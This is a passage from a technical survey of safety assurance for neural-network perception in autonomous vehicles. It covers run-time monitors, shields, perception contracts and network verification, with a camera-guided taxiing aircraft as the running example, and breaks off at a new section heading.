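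### What the fail-safe action has to achieve

The safety guarantee also depends on what happens after the alarm. Pasareanu calls for a "safe fail state" in her slides. In the PRISM model, the run ends when the monitor reaches the abort state, but a real aircraft would still be moving.

The aircraft in the benchmark mentioned earlier taxis at 5 metres per second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 6.25 metres to stop, and if it points 35 degrees to the right, it moves 3.6 metres sideways while it brakes. If it starts closer than that to the edge, it leaves the taxiway even though the monitor intervened in time according to the model. The problem is worst at R→, where the published assumption forbids going straight, because an aircraft that brakes without steering goes straight for a few more metres.

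Engineers could include the braking in the analysis and count every state from which braking is unsafe as an error. If braking is modelled as one more step straight ahead in the nine-state model, R→ and L← become errors. The monitor must then keep the aircraft out of both, so at C↑ it can accept only L→, C↑ and R←, the three estimates that make the controller go straight. TaxiNet's error rates imply that the monitor would stop the aircraft at the first image in 34% of runs. Most of the published assumption's tolerance for single mistakes therefore depends on an abort that works instantly. A fail-safe action that steers back towards the line before braking would preserve more of this tolerance, but the system would need to know which side of the line the aircraft is on.

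Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace that deals with these problems more directly. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A network again estimates the position of the centre line from camera images, while conventional programs estimate the aircraft's distance from the line independently:

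- The preferred program integrates the velocity measured by satellite positioning (GPS).
- A second program finds the centre line in the camera image with traditional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- A third program integrates measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two, and serves only when both are unavailable.

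The third program is also a form of dead reckoning, and Cofer treats it as the last resort. But it has more information than the estimate-only monitor, because an accelerometer detects the push of a gust, which does not appear in a record of commands.

The system uses the most trustworthy of these estimates and the aircraft's braking profile to predict where the aircraft would come to rest, then issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. At half the speed, the aircraft in the example above would stop in about 1.6 metres instead of 6.25. A separate check of whether the camera images resemble the training data helps determine when to resume normal operation. This design reduces unnecessary stops on the runway, which Cofer lists as a goal alongside safety.

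To test the architecture, the developers deliberately used badly trained networks. One had been trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another had been trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the runs that Cofer shows, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs demonstrate that the architecture can work, but not how often it would fail.

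Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing they can, because GPS and a painted line offer simple alternatives. A car that has to recognise pedestrians has no equally simple substitute for its perception network.

Some monitors can wait before they abort. For the same aircraft, Pasareanu describes checks on the network's internal activations that flag images the network is likely to get wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass. The system aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot, only after a set number of failed checks. The estimate-only monitor can't wait as long, because each estimate it rejects would break a limit at the next step.

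### Filtering commands instead of estimates

A related technique, shielding, restricts the commands a system may carry out. At R→, a shield would permit only a left turn, whatever the network's output. Unlike a monitor that stops the aircraft, a shield can let the system continue with a safe command.

Păsăreanu and colleagues claim that their method can prevent errors earlier than shielding because it monitors the network's outputs rather than the controller's actions. For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor acts earlier only by the time the controller takes to choose a command, which is negligible. Each estimate produces one command, and the assumption forbids an estimate exactly when that command is unsafe, so a shield with the same information about the aircraft's position would intervene at the same step, before the aircraft moves.

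If the controller reacted with a delay, so that each command depended on the previous estimate instead of the current one, the monitor would act a full step earlier than a shield only if engineers extended the 2023 algorithm to rule out estimates that lead to a dead end. With this delay, a dangerous estimate does no harm until the next image has arrived. Without the extension, the algorithm would accept that estimate and then reject every estimate at the next image. By then, a shield would reject the command too.

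A shield also needs to know where the aircraft is, and recent work has tried to supply this information when perception is unreliable. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) discusses an existing type of shield that considers only which estimates are possible in each state, not how probable they are. The shield tracks the states the vehicle might be in and removes those incompatible with the latest estimate. It is sound, but the paper shows that it may be too conservative to be usable in problems of interest.

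The estimate-only monitor is in effect the extreme case of this approach, because it treats every estimate as possible in every state and so cannot rule out any state. Using TaxiNet's measured errors would not solve the problem in the gust example either. The network sometimes reports C↑ at R→, so the estimate C↑ still leaves both states possible. The kind of perception contract that Miao and colleagues invert would help only if it excluded that error.

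*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. The method uses images with known true states to adjust the network so that it outputs a set of possible states rather than one. This set contains the true state with a probability the user chooses, and the shield selects the permitted actions based on the whole set. The guarantee is local and does not by itself give the probability that a whole run is safe, which the paper measures separately by model checking.

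### Estimating whether an assumption holds

If a vehicle can't observe whether an assumption about its true state holds, it can still estimate the probability that it does. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this for any system verified under explicit assumptions in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. One assumption is that the measured distance to an obstacle differs from the true distance by at most a fixed amount. Since the true distance is unknown, a monitor can give only a degree of confidence that the assumption holds.

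The monitoring is also meant to avoid alarms over violations that don't matter at the time. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the assumption that it never misses one is irrelevant for the moment. If it has detected nothing, the accuracy of the measured distance is irrelevant because the controller doesn't use it. A logical formula specifies which assumptions have to hold in each situation, and the system combines the confidence values according to that formula.

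Applied to the gust example, this approach would let the perfect network continue. Suppose a gust occurs in 1% of straight steps. TaxiNet reports C↑ for 65% of images taken at C↑ and for 15% of those taken at R→. If it reports C↑ after one straight step, the probability that the aircraft is really at R→ is

> (0.01 × 0.15) / (0.01 × 0.15 + 0.99 × 0.65) ≈ 0.2%.

The controller could then go straight with 99.8% confidence that this is safe, in a case where the estimate-only monitor has to stop the aircraft. But the calculation depends on the frequency of gusts and the network's error rates, which the worst-case method was designed to work without knowing. If fog makes the network report C↑ more often at R→, the stated confidence is too high.

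Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) developed and tested the proposal in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. A monitor's confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where the monitor's confidence is 80%. They calibrated each monitor on recorded data and then combined the calibrated confidences, for example by multiplying them. They proved that if the assumptions suffice for safety, the combined monitor overestimates the probability of safety by no more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold.

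In a simulation, an underwater vehicle had to turn sharply to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and in a third of the runs a fin might jam. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state from which verification had succeeded, and the other estimated whether it was behaving as its model predicted. The table shows how well the monitors separated safe from unsafe outcomes in this test and in a second test, where an underpowered car had to climb a hill. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

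| Monitor | Underwater vehicle | Car on a hill |
|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Model only | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Product of both | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped for the car but only slightly for the underwater vehicle. When the assumptions failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6% of cases and the car in 18%, so a violation usually meant danger. Ruchkin and colleagues stress that this depends on choosing suitable assumptions. For example, if verification succeeds only without measurement noise, a monitor on a real vehicle will sound the alarm almost all the time.

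The full assumption would be a good candidate for such a monitor, because it is as permissive as safety allows. With a sound model of the aircraft, it would also cover disturbances such as gusts without forbidding correct estimates that are safe to act on. Nobody appears to have tried this combination yet.

In experiments by Ruchkin and colleagues, adjusting the calibration to penalise overconfidence more heavily stopped the product of the two monitors from overestimating safety for the underwater vehicle. For the car, the product still overestimated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst confidence range, and one of the two monitors became less conservative at confidence levels of 90% and above. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence monitors as an early warning rather than as the final measure of safety. Their position paper leaves open how a vehicle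 should respond to falling confidence, since the right response depends on which assumption has failed. A blurred sonar image, for example, calls for a different manoeuvre from a jammed fin.

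## In which environments does the perception behave as required?

The six local specifications for the taxiing aircraft list the acceptable estimates in each position, but not when the network will produce them. The specifications are the same at noon and at dusk because the worst-case analysis leaves out the camera and the weather. Before using the system, an airline would need to know in what light and how much fog it works, a set of conditions engineers call the operational design domain. To find it, engineers have to run the actual network in many conditions and check its estimates against the specifications.

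### Perception contracts

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. It uses perception contracts, which the group had already tried on lane-keeping vehicles. This is a different group from the one that surveyed assumptions in 104 papers.

Let o(x, e) be the estimate that the perception side produces when the true state is x and the environment is e. Here e is a short list of numbers, such as the brightness and the angle of the sun. For a set of environments E, a perception contract is a map M that assigns a set of estimates to each true state and meets two conditions:

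- Conformance: for every state x in a chosen region and every e in E, the estimate o(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system stays safe even if, in each state x, the controller may receive any estimate in M(x).

If both hold, the real system is safe in every environment in E, because the safety proof covers every estimate the network gives. The chosen region has to contain every state the system can reach. Li and colleagues point out that a very rough overestimate of these states is enough, so the requirement is not circular even though the reachable states depend on the perception.

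Like a contract, a local specification assigns a set of estimates to each true state, but it is derived from the controller and the dynamics alone. A contract must include the estimates the network was observed to produce. In the nine-state taxiing model, a map M is correct exactly when M(x) stays within the local specification at every state x the aircraft can reach under M, so the contract must also stay within the specification at those states.

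No contract fits all of TaxiNet's test images. The network's mistakes at C↑ can take the aircraft to R→, where about a quarter of its estimates are forbidden. But if all the forbidden estimates came from dusk images, a contract would fit the images from the rest of the day. We can therefore look for the operating conditions by removing environments until a contract fits.

A contract, however, depends on a particular network, so it needs new data when developers retrain that network, whereas the weakest assumption stays the same. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs from one version of a network to the next as an open problem.

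### How to fit a contract to data

Li and colleagues represent M(x) as a ball of estimates. Their program runs the perception software on random pairs of states and environments. It fits one function to the centre of the ball, which is roughly the typical estimate for a given true state. It then fits a second function to the radius, so that a chosen share of the estimates falls inside the ball. The radius can vary with the state. According to Mitra and colleagues, a single error bound for all states works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more.

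No real network is likely to stay inside such a ball every time, so the user sets a target for conformance, such as 90%. The number of samples the program needs is

> n = −ln δ / (2ε²),

where ε is the tolerable gap between measured and true conformance, and δ is the probability that the gap is larger. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this gives about 34,500 samples. Strictly, the formula applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, and the program fits the contract to the same samples on which it measures conformance. With so many samples the difference is probably small, but a fresh set would settle the matter.

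The earlier lane-keeping studies, as Mitra and colleagues describe them, instead searched only among maps that satisfy correctness and chose the one that agreed best with the data. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) did this for a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. The study examined how the precision of the result depends on how the analyst divides up the states, the mix of environments, and whether the proof tracks the vehicle's heading as well as its distance from the lane centre.

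Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, applies the idea to lane tracking, a farm robot that follows rows of corn, and drones that fly in formation. He reports assurance for all three systems, though he checked the fit between network and map by simulation and did not prove it. Because such maps skip the image, they also avoid an enormous input space, which Hsieh puts at more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible values for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

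### An algorithm that searches for safe conditions

Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaRePC, starts with a set of initial states, a set of environments and a requirement, which is a region the vehicle must not leave. It also needs one nominal environment in which the system works from at least one initial state.

1. Fit a contract to data from all the environments, and put the whole set of initial states in a queue.
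2. Take a set of initial states from the queue. Compute an overestimate of the states the vehicle can reach from it at each moment if the perception may report anything the contract allows.
3. If all these states satisfy the requirement at every moment, the set is safe. Go on to the next set in the queue.
4. If at some moment none of them satisfies it, stop and report the initial states and the remaining environments as a counterexample.
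5. If at some moment only some of them satisfy it, split the set of initial states in two and return both halves to the queue. Remove environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, but keep the nominal one. Fit a new contract to the remaining data.
6. When the queue is empty, return the latest contract and the environments that are left.

A result can be inconclusive because the initial states are too spread out or because the conditions vary too much. Step 5 addresses both causes at once without determining which one applies, so the algorithm may discard environments when splitting the initial states would have been enough. The conditions it returns may therefore not be the largest safe set, whereas the weakest assumption is by definition as permissive as safety allows.

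Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops with a contract or a counterexample if three conditions hold. First, the perception must conform to each contract. Second, as the environments shrink towards the nominal one, the contracts must converge to the network's actual output there, and the computed reachable states must converge to a single path. Third, the system must satisfy or violate the requirement with some margin. If a path only touched the boundary of the safe region, the algorithm could keep splitting forever.

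The contracts were tested for convergence on 80,000 samples from the landing system. After three rounds of shrinking, the contract lay inside the original one. After six, it lay inside the third-round contract and still contained the network's output in nominal conditions. This supports the assumption that the contracts converge but doesn't prove it.

### Light, sun and fog

The landing system's six-dimensional state consists of the aircraft's position, two angles and its speed. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a conventional algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft starts about 2.3 kilometres out at a height of about 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. It must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. In the simulation, the ambient light ranged from 0.2 to 1.2, with a nominal value of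 1.0, and the angle of a spotlight that represented the sun ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

The drone has a twelve-dimensional state. Its perception software keeps many guesses about the drone's position and favours those that match the camera image. The researchers varied the fog and ambient light in a photorealistic simulation of their laboratory.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
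| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Target for conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the data used to fit the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs within the conditions found | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside them | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The drone's safe conditions form a roughly round region around clear air and full light. The aircraft's region is less regular. The algorithm removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed conditions with light of 0.95 to 1.1, close to the nominal value, when the sun stood at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees), because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles but with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, the system worked reliably because the sunlight compensated for the dimness. Separate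 limits for brightness and sun angle would therefore either allow the glare or forbid safe conditions.

The algorithm found a counterexample when the aircraft could start at any height from 100 to 140 metres, instead of 118 to 122. All 30 simulations from there left the boxes. Because the algorithm never removes the nominal environment, this suggests that the problem was the starting position rather than the light.

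The proof of safety assumes that every estimate lies inside the contract. In the 30 safe landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates fell outside it, or about 14 per landing. One landing left the region that the contract implies the aircraft can reach, though it stayed within the boxes. The proof doesn't cover a landing with an estimate outside the contract, so the evidence that such landings are safe comes from the simulations. Even if one landing in ten failed, 30 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. Not all the removed conditions are dangerous, since two of the ten landings under them succeeded.

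All of this also depends on the simulator and on how often each condition appears in the samples. Mitra and colleagues warn that such contracts are valid only within a narrow range of operating conditions, and that a simulation may not match the place of deployment. The aircraft must also detect when it leaves that range. Mitra and colleagues describe work by Torfah and colleagues, who specify the operating conditions in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes and traffic. An algorithm uses the Scenic program to learn a monitor, which predicts whether the vehicle is about to leave the permitted conditions using only quantities the vehicle can measure.

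### From an estimate back to the true state

A vehicle can't check a perception contract while it operates, because M(x) depends on the true state x, which the vehicle doesn't know. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses an inverse contract, which takes the estimate and what the vehicle knows about its own state and returns a set that should contain the true value. The inverse contract's error is the probability that the true value lies outside that set.

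A small neural network learns to output this set as an ellipsoid. The training penalises ellipsoids for missing the true value and for being large. Without the penalty on size, the network could return an ellipsoid that fills the whole room, which would always contain the true value but be useless.

In their experiment, a quadcopter 36 centimetres wide had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high on a landing pad. A motion-capture system measured the quadcopter's position, but the quadcopter had to find the pad with its camera. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-capture system weren't synchronised. If the ellipsoid fitted inside the box, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise, it flew towards the pad as far as the ellipsoid's surface and measured again.

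With the inverse contract, the quadcopter landed safely in all ten runs. A version that treated every estimate as almost exact failed in nine. But that version always trusted its first measurement, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the inverse contract and how much from measuring again from closer up. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a new measurement may not be more accurate than the last, so the quadcopter might keep measuring and never land.

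They also tested what happens when the camera images lag further behind. The buffer size, a setting in the camera software, controls the lag.

| Buffer size | Share of true values outside the ellipsoid |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

Sun and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the ellipsoids are no larger than necessary. It also means that changing one setting can make the contract wrong more than fifty times as often. The first figure is rather uncertain, since they mention only about 300 measurements per test, and a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%. They also prove an upper bound on the error, but one of its terms grows with √(p/N), where p is the number of parameters in the network and N is the number of training samples. From the layer sizes they give, p is about 11,000, while N is 5,000, so the bound is informative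 only if the constants that multiply this term are very small.

The correction by Miao and colleagues (2026) relies on the same inversion. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 driving scenarios, in which the car had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real networks, YOLOv8 and LaneNet, which date from 2023 or earlier. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. It lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average.

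The paper attributes the remaining 12 failures to the inferred set sometimes not containing the true state. On test data, the set contained it 91.2% of the time. But the choice of controller clearly mattered too. With the same networks, roads and weather, nine of the failures occurred with one controller and three with another, while the third was safe in every scenario.

The safety proof for this method uses only conformance, although Miao and colleagues define a perception contract as one that satisfies both conformance and correctness. If both held for the original controller, the car would already be safe and wouldn't need correcting. The proof also assumes that any command that keeps the riskiest possible state safe will keep less risky ones safe too. That is plausible for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle at 20 metres also stops for one at 30. It isn't true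 of steering in general, because a sharp left turn that may save a car at the right-hand edge of its lane would put a car at the left-hand edge off the road, even though both are equally close to danger. The assumption is therefore safe to use only when the inferred set lies on one side of the lane.

### Searching only where an error matters

Fitting a contract requires samples from the whole range of states and environments, including the many where a wrong estimate would do no harm. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia first identify where an error could matter and then test the network only there. Their method looks for failures but doesn't try to prove there are none.

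The example is a car that brakes automatically when a network detects an obstacle in the camera image. The car must never come closer to the obstacle than a set distance. The method has five steps.

1. Replace the network with a perfect one, and find the initial speeds and distances from which the car stays safe.
2. Do the same with a network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the situations that are safe with the perfect network and unsafe with the wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty.
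4. Search this region for images that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete system in the situations where these images occur. If the car comes too close, the method has found a real failure. If not, update the region and search again.

A car that is already too fast and too close to stop falls outside the region, because no network could prevent a collision. A car too far away to reach the obstacle during the simulation also falls outside it.

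For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues take a picture of a car on a desert road and vary only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They choose 1,000 combinations that cover the possibilities more evenly than random ones would. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on the resulting pictures. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss those in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training images contained too few of them. Inception-v3 did better overall but missed one nearby car on the left, although it recognised the cars in similar pictures. Developers can use such results to choose new training images, whether or not the errors lead to a crash.

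Steps 1 and 2 resemble the optimistic and pessimistic checks of Păsăreanu and colleagues, but a network that is always wrong isn't the worst case. A taxiing network that always reports L→ is wrong every time but does no harm in the model, while the mistakes L↑ and C↑ in succession cause an accident. An analyst who compared perfect perception only with the network that always reports L→ would conclude that errors don't matter. This is less of a problem for the emergency brake, because its network gives only two answers and missing an obstacle is plainly the dangerous error. Dreossi and colleagues also allow the analyst to skip step 2 and search every situation that is safe with perfect perception, which avoids this problem but makes the search longer.

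According to Mitra and colleagues, the method has found failures in driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters, far more than methods that analyse a network's internals can usually handle. A system may still be unsafe if the method finds no failures.

### How far the environment may deviate

Engineers can also describe an environment by its behaviour instead of by measured quantities such as brightness. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) models the environment as a labelled transition system, the same kind of model that the 2023 algorithm uses for the aircraft. It then computes how far the environment may depart from its expected behaviour before the system becomes unsafe.

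A deviation d is a set of extra transitions. Adding them to the environment E gives a new environment E_d, and the controller C tolerates the deviation if E_d ∥ C ⊨ P. The gust that pushes the taxiing aircraft from C↑ to R→ is a deviation. With perfect perception, the controller tolerates it by bringing the aircraft back to C↑ in three steps.

A system that tolerates a deviation also tolerates every subset of it, so only the largest tolerated deviations need to be listed. To find them, the algorithm adds every possible transition between the environment's existing states and composes the result with the controller and the property. It then searches for every way to remove added transitions so that the system cannot reach the error state. It keeps all the original transitions because the expected behaviour must remain possible. Analysts can also rule out deviations that are physically impossible.

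The algorithm may have to examine 2^(|Q_E| · |Q_C| · (|Q_P| − 1)) sets of states, where |Q_E|, |Q_C| and |Q_P| are the numbers of states in the environment, the controller and the property. With ten states each for the environment and the controller, and two for the property, that is 2¹⁰⁰ sets. Meira-Góes and colleagues reduce the work by skipping sets whose states aren't connected, but this doesn't help in the worst case.

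They applied the method to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaws caused several deaths. The environment is the nurse at the keyboard, and the machine must not fire an X-ray beam until a part called the flattener is in place. Models of the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, both meet this requirement if the nurse types the commands in the intended order, and differ only when she deviates from it. If she selects the electron beam, presses the "up" key and changes to X-rays, the Therac-20 remains safe because it has a hardware lock, but the Therac-25 can fire before the flattener is in place. When the researchers changed the model of the Therac-25 so that its software ignored the keyboard until the flattener was in place, it tolerated exactly the same deviations as the Therac-20. The flaw was well known before the study, so the result shows that the method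 can expose such an error, but not that anyone would have used it in time.

A system can have several largest deviations, although it has only one weakest assumption for a given interface. In the taxiing aircraft example, suppose the environment is a perfect perception side and deviations can only add wrong estimates that depend on the current true state. One largest deviation adds every mistake that the local specifications allow. Another adds only the estimates L→ and R← at C↑, but any estimate in the other states. It is safe because the aircraft then always goes straight and never leaves C↑. The two can't be combined safely, since a mistake from the first would take the aircraft to R→, where the second allows any estimate. The full assumption accepts both perception sides because it is defined over whole sequences of actuals and estimates, and no sequence from either one leads to an accident.

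To apply the method to weather, an engineer would have to know which transitions the weather adds to the model. A gust is easy to add because it moves the aircraft in a known way. Fog affects the camera images, so the transitions it adds depend on the wrong estimates a particular network gives in fog. The engineer can learn these only by running that network on foggy images.

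## Can it be proved that a given network meets the assumption?

Running a network on foggy images shows only its outputs for those images. A proof that it meets the assumption would have to cover every image the camera could take. For the taxiing aircraft at R→, the proof would have to show that the network outputs C→, R↑ or R→ in any light and weather.

Programs called network verifiers can prove statements about infinitely many inputs at once. A verifier might prove, for example, that the estimated position stays above 2.7 metres as long as no pixel differs by more than 1% from its value in a given photograph. But the assumption relates the network's output to the aircraft's true position, not to pixel values.

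A model of how states become images would close the gap. Let g(p, θ, z) be the image that the camera takes at position p and heading θ under conditions z, and let N be the network. The local specification for R→ then becomes

> N(g(p, θ, z)) ∈ E′ for all p from 2.7 to 8, all θ from 11.66 to 35 and all z in Z,

where E′ contains the acceptable estimates and Z the conditions that the proof should cover. If g is itself a neural network, a verifier can treat g and N as one network with a handful of inputs. It would look for a state and conditions that produce an estimated position below −2.7, an estimated heading below −11.67, or a position below 2.7 together with a heading below 11.66.

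Proving all six local specifications this way would establish the full assumption and so complete the assume-guarantee argument for the modelled aircraft. TaxiNet's error rates at R→ show that it would fail. Even for a much better network, the proof would be only as reliable as g.

### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

Most verifiers compute bounds for each layer of a network from the bounds for the previous layer. Suppose a tiny network computes max(x, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) for an input x between 0 and 2, and the claim is that the output never falls below −0.5. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are too loose to settle the claim because they are computed as if the two terms varied independently, when both depend on the same x.

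The verifier therefore splits the range at 1. If x is at most 1, the second term is 0 and the output can't be negative. If x is at least 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so the output can't be negative here either, which proves the claim. Real tools use tighter bounds than these but may still need an enormous number of splits. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

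### Contracts for regions of the input space

An early proposal did without a model of the camera. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, started from training inputs whose correct labels were known. A clustering algorithm groups inputs that are close together and share a label, which gives a region with centre c and radius r. A verifier called Reluplex then tries to prove a contract for that region:

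> |x − c| < r ⇒ Label(x) = Label(c).

If this fails, the verifier can still try to prove that the network never gives one particular wrong label in the region. For a traffic light, an engineer might tolerate a network that reads green as yellow, but not one that reads red as green. Local specifications also distinguish tolerable errors from intolerable ones.

They tested the idea on ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and five numerical inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. From about 2.7 million labelled inputs, the method found 177 regions it could prove safe. In 125, the network gives no wrong advice, and in the other 52 it avoids specific wrong advice. One contract guarantees the advice "clear of conflict" whenever the five normalised inputs differ from (0.19, 0.31,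 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) by at most 0.28 in total. If each input spans a range of length 1, this region fills at most 0.05% of the input space, and 177 regions of this size would cover at most about 8%.

ACAS Xu is also an easier case than a camera, because its inputs describe the state directly. The paper's other example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The brakes and their software guarantee that the car stops within three seconds of the network reporting red. The region contracts guarantee that the network reports red for images close to certain known pictures of red lights. Neither guarantee covers a red light whose image lies outside every region, so the car may drive through it. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is conditional and proposes run-time guards that trigger a fail-safe action for any input outside the regions. How well the car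 works would then depend on how often ordinary images fall inside the regions, which the ACAS Xu experiment can't show.

The proof has a second gap, inside the regions. The paper hypothesizes, based on the density of the cluster, that every image near an image of a red light also shows a red light. If a region included a picture of a green light, the proof would establish that the network gets that picture wrong.

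Mitra and colleagues conclude that such a contract is certain to hold but may not be strong enough to make the system safe. The weakest assumption is always strong enough, but the network may not satisfy it. They also doubt that engineers can easily write contracts by hand that are both strong enough for safety and simple enough for a verifier.

### Calculating the image from the geometry

The most explicit model of a camera is geometric. In a pinhole camera, every point of the scene appears where a straight line from it through the pinhole meets the image. NNLander-VeriF, one of the surveyed methods, rewrites the equations for this projection of an airport runway as a neural network and joins it to the network that lands the aircraft. A verifier can analyse the two together for a range of positions. The proof holds only for a runway with the modelled dimensions and markings, so a different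 runway requires a new model. The proof would also no longer hold if there were a shadow across the markings or water on the lens.

A second method keeps the camera and the scene separate, with the scene given as a list of triangles. Because an image has a finite number of pixels, a small movement of the camera often leaves the image exactly the same. The method divides the possible camera positions into "image-invariant regions", and the camera captures the same image from every position in a region. The analyst runs the network only once per region, so the approach hardly depends on the network's size. The difficulty is instead the number of regions, which can be as large as the number of different images the camera could produce. The largest scenes in the experiments had 800 triangle edges and took about an hour. A later version groups similar images by giving each pixel a range of values,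 which makes the analysis much faster. But the network then has to be safe for every image in the group, so the analysis again needs bounds on the network's output.

### Images made of moving parts

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, build the image from parts that move separately. One of their examples is the Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms. The state determines how far each arm's picture turns and where the second arm's picture is attached to the first. If α₁ and α₂ are the shares of a pixel that the two arms cover, Y₁ and Y₂ their brightness, and Y₀ the brightness of the background, the pixel has the brightness

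> Y = α₂Y₂ + (1 − α₂)(α₁Y₁ + (1 − α₁)Y₀).

Suppose a single black arm covers between 20% and 60% of a pixel on a white background as its angle varies. The pixel's brightness then lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The method finds more informative bounds by enclosing each pixel's brightness between two linear functions of the angle, which partly capture how one pixel darkens as its neighbour brightens. It then passes these bounds through the controller and the dynamics to obtain a set containing every state the robot can reach in the next step.

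Estornell and colleagues applied this to three systems: the Acrobot, a pendulum, and a cart that balances a pole. Each used a six-layer network that turns colour images directly into control commands. Bounding one image of 100 × 100 pixels took 4 to 26 seconds. The computed sets were useful for several steps but grew looser over time, most noticeably for the Acrobot with the largest images. The same bounds could be used to check a local specification if a perception network replaced the controller.

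The proof covers every image that the listed parts can form, and it does not need a learned model of the scene. It no longer holds if the scene contains anything missing from the list, such as a reflection or a second robot. The method also requires a scene that divides into separate objects in this way, and a taxiway with cracks, puddles and changing light has no short list of parts. The paper accepts that applying the results outside a simulator would need further guarantees.

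### Images from a generative network

Generative networks learn to produce images from examples, so nobody has to describe the scene. As Mitra and colleagues explain, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, for the taxiing aircraft. In a GAN, one network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the two improve together. Here the generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, along with two other numbers between −0.8 and 0.8, called latents, which account for other differences between images. The perception network in this study takes greyscale images of only 8 × 16 pixels, compared with 360 × 200 for TaxiNet.

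A successful proof covers every image the generator can produce from the permitted states and latents, but the real aircraft's camera may take a picture that the generator can't produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measure how well the generator captures the range of plausible images, but a good average score doesn't rule out a missing image that makes the network fail. The latents also have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell whether the range from −0.8 to 0.8 includes dusk.

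One way to relax the requirement is to ignore image differences that don't affect the controller. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires only that the controller respond to the model's image roughly as it would to the real one. For the taxiing aircraft, the model could get the texture of the concrete wrong as long as the estimate stayed in the same interval. But a model fitted to one controller may not suit another, and a close match on sampled states doesn't rule out a rare state where the responses differ. This model also produces only one image for each state, so a proof based on it can't cover a range of weather.

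Another approach starts with a model of perfect perception and adds noise learned from real data. It uses separate noise models for ordinary disturbances, such as blur, and severe ones, such as reflected laser pulses. The proof depends on the real noise staying within what the noise models can produce.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that has almost the form of a local specification. A generator produces an image from the distance to a vehicle and four noise values, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier has to prove that for a small range of true distances, the estimate stays within a slightly larger range. However, the estimator is the network that was trained to judge this generator's images, so a proof gives little information about a perception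 network built for a real car.

### World models with physical conditions

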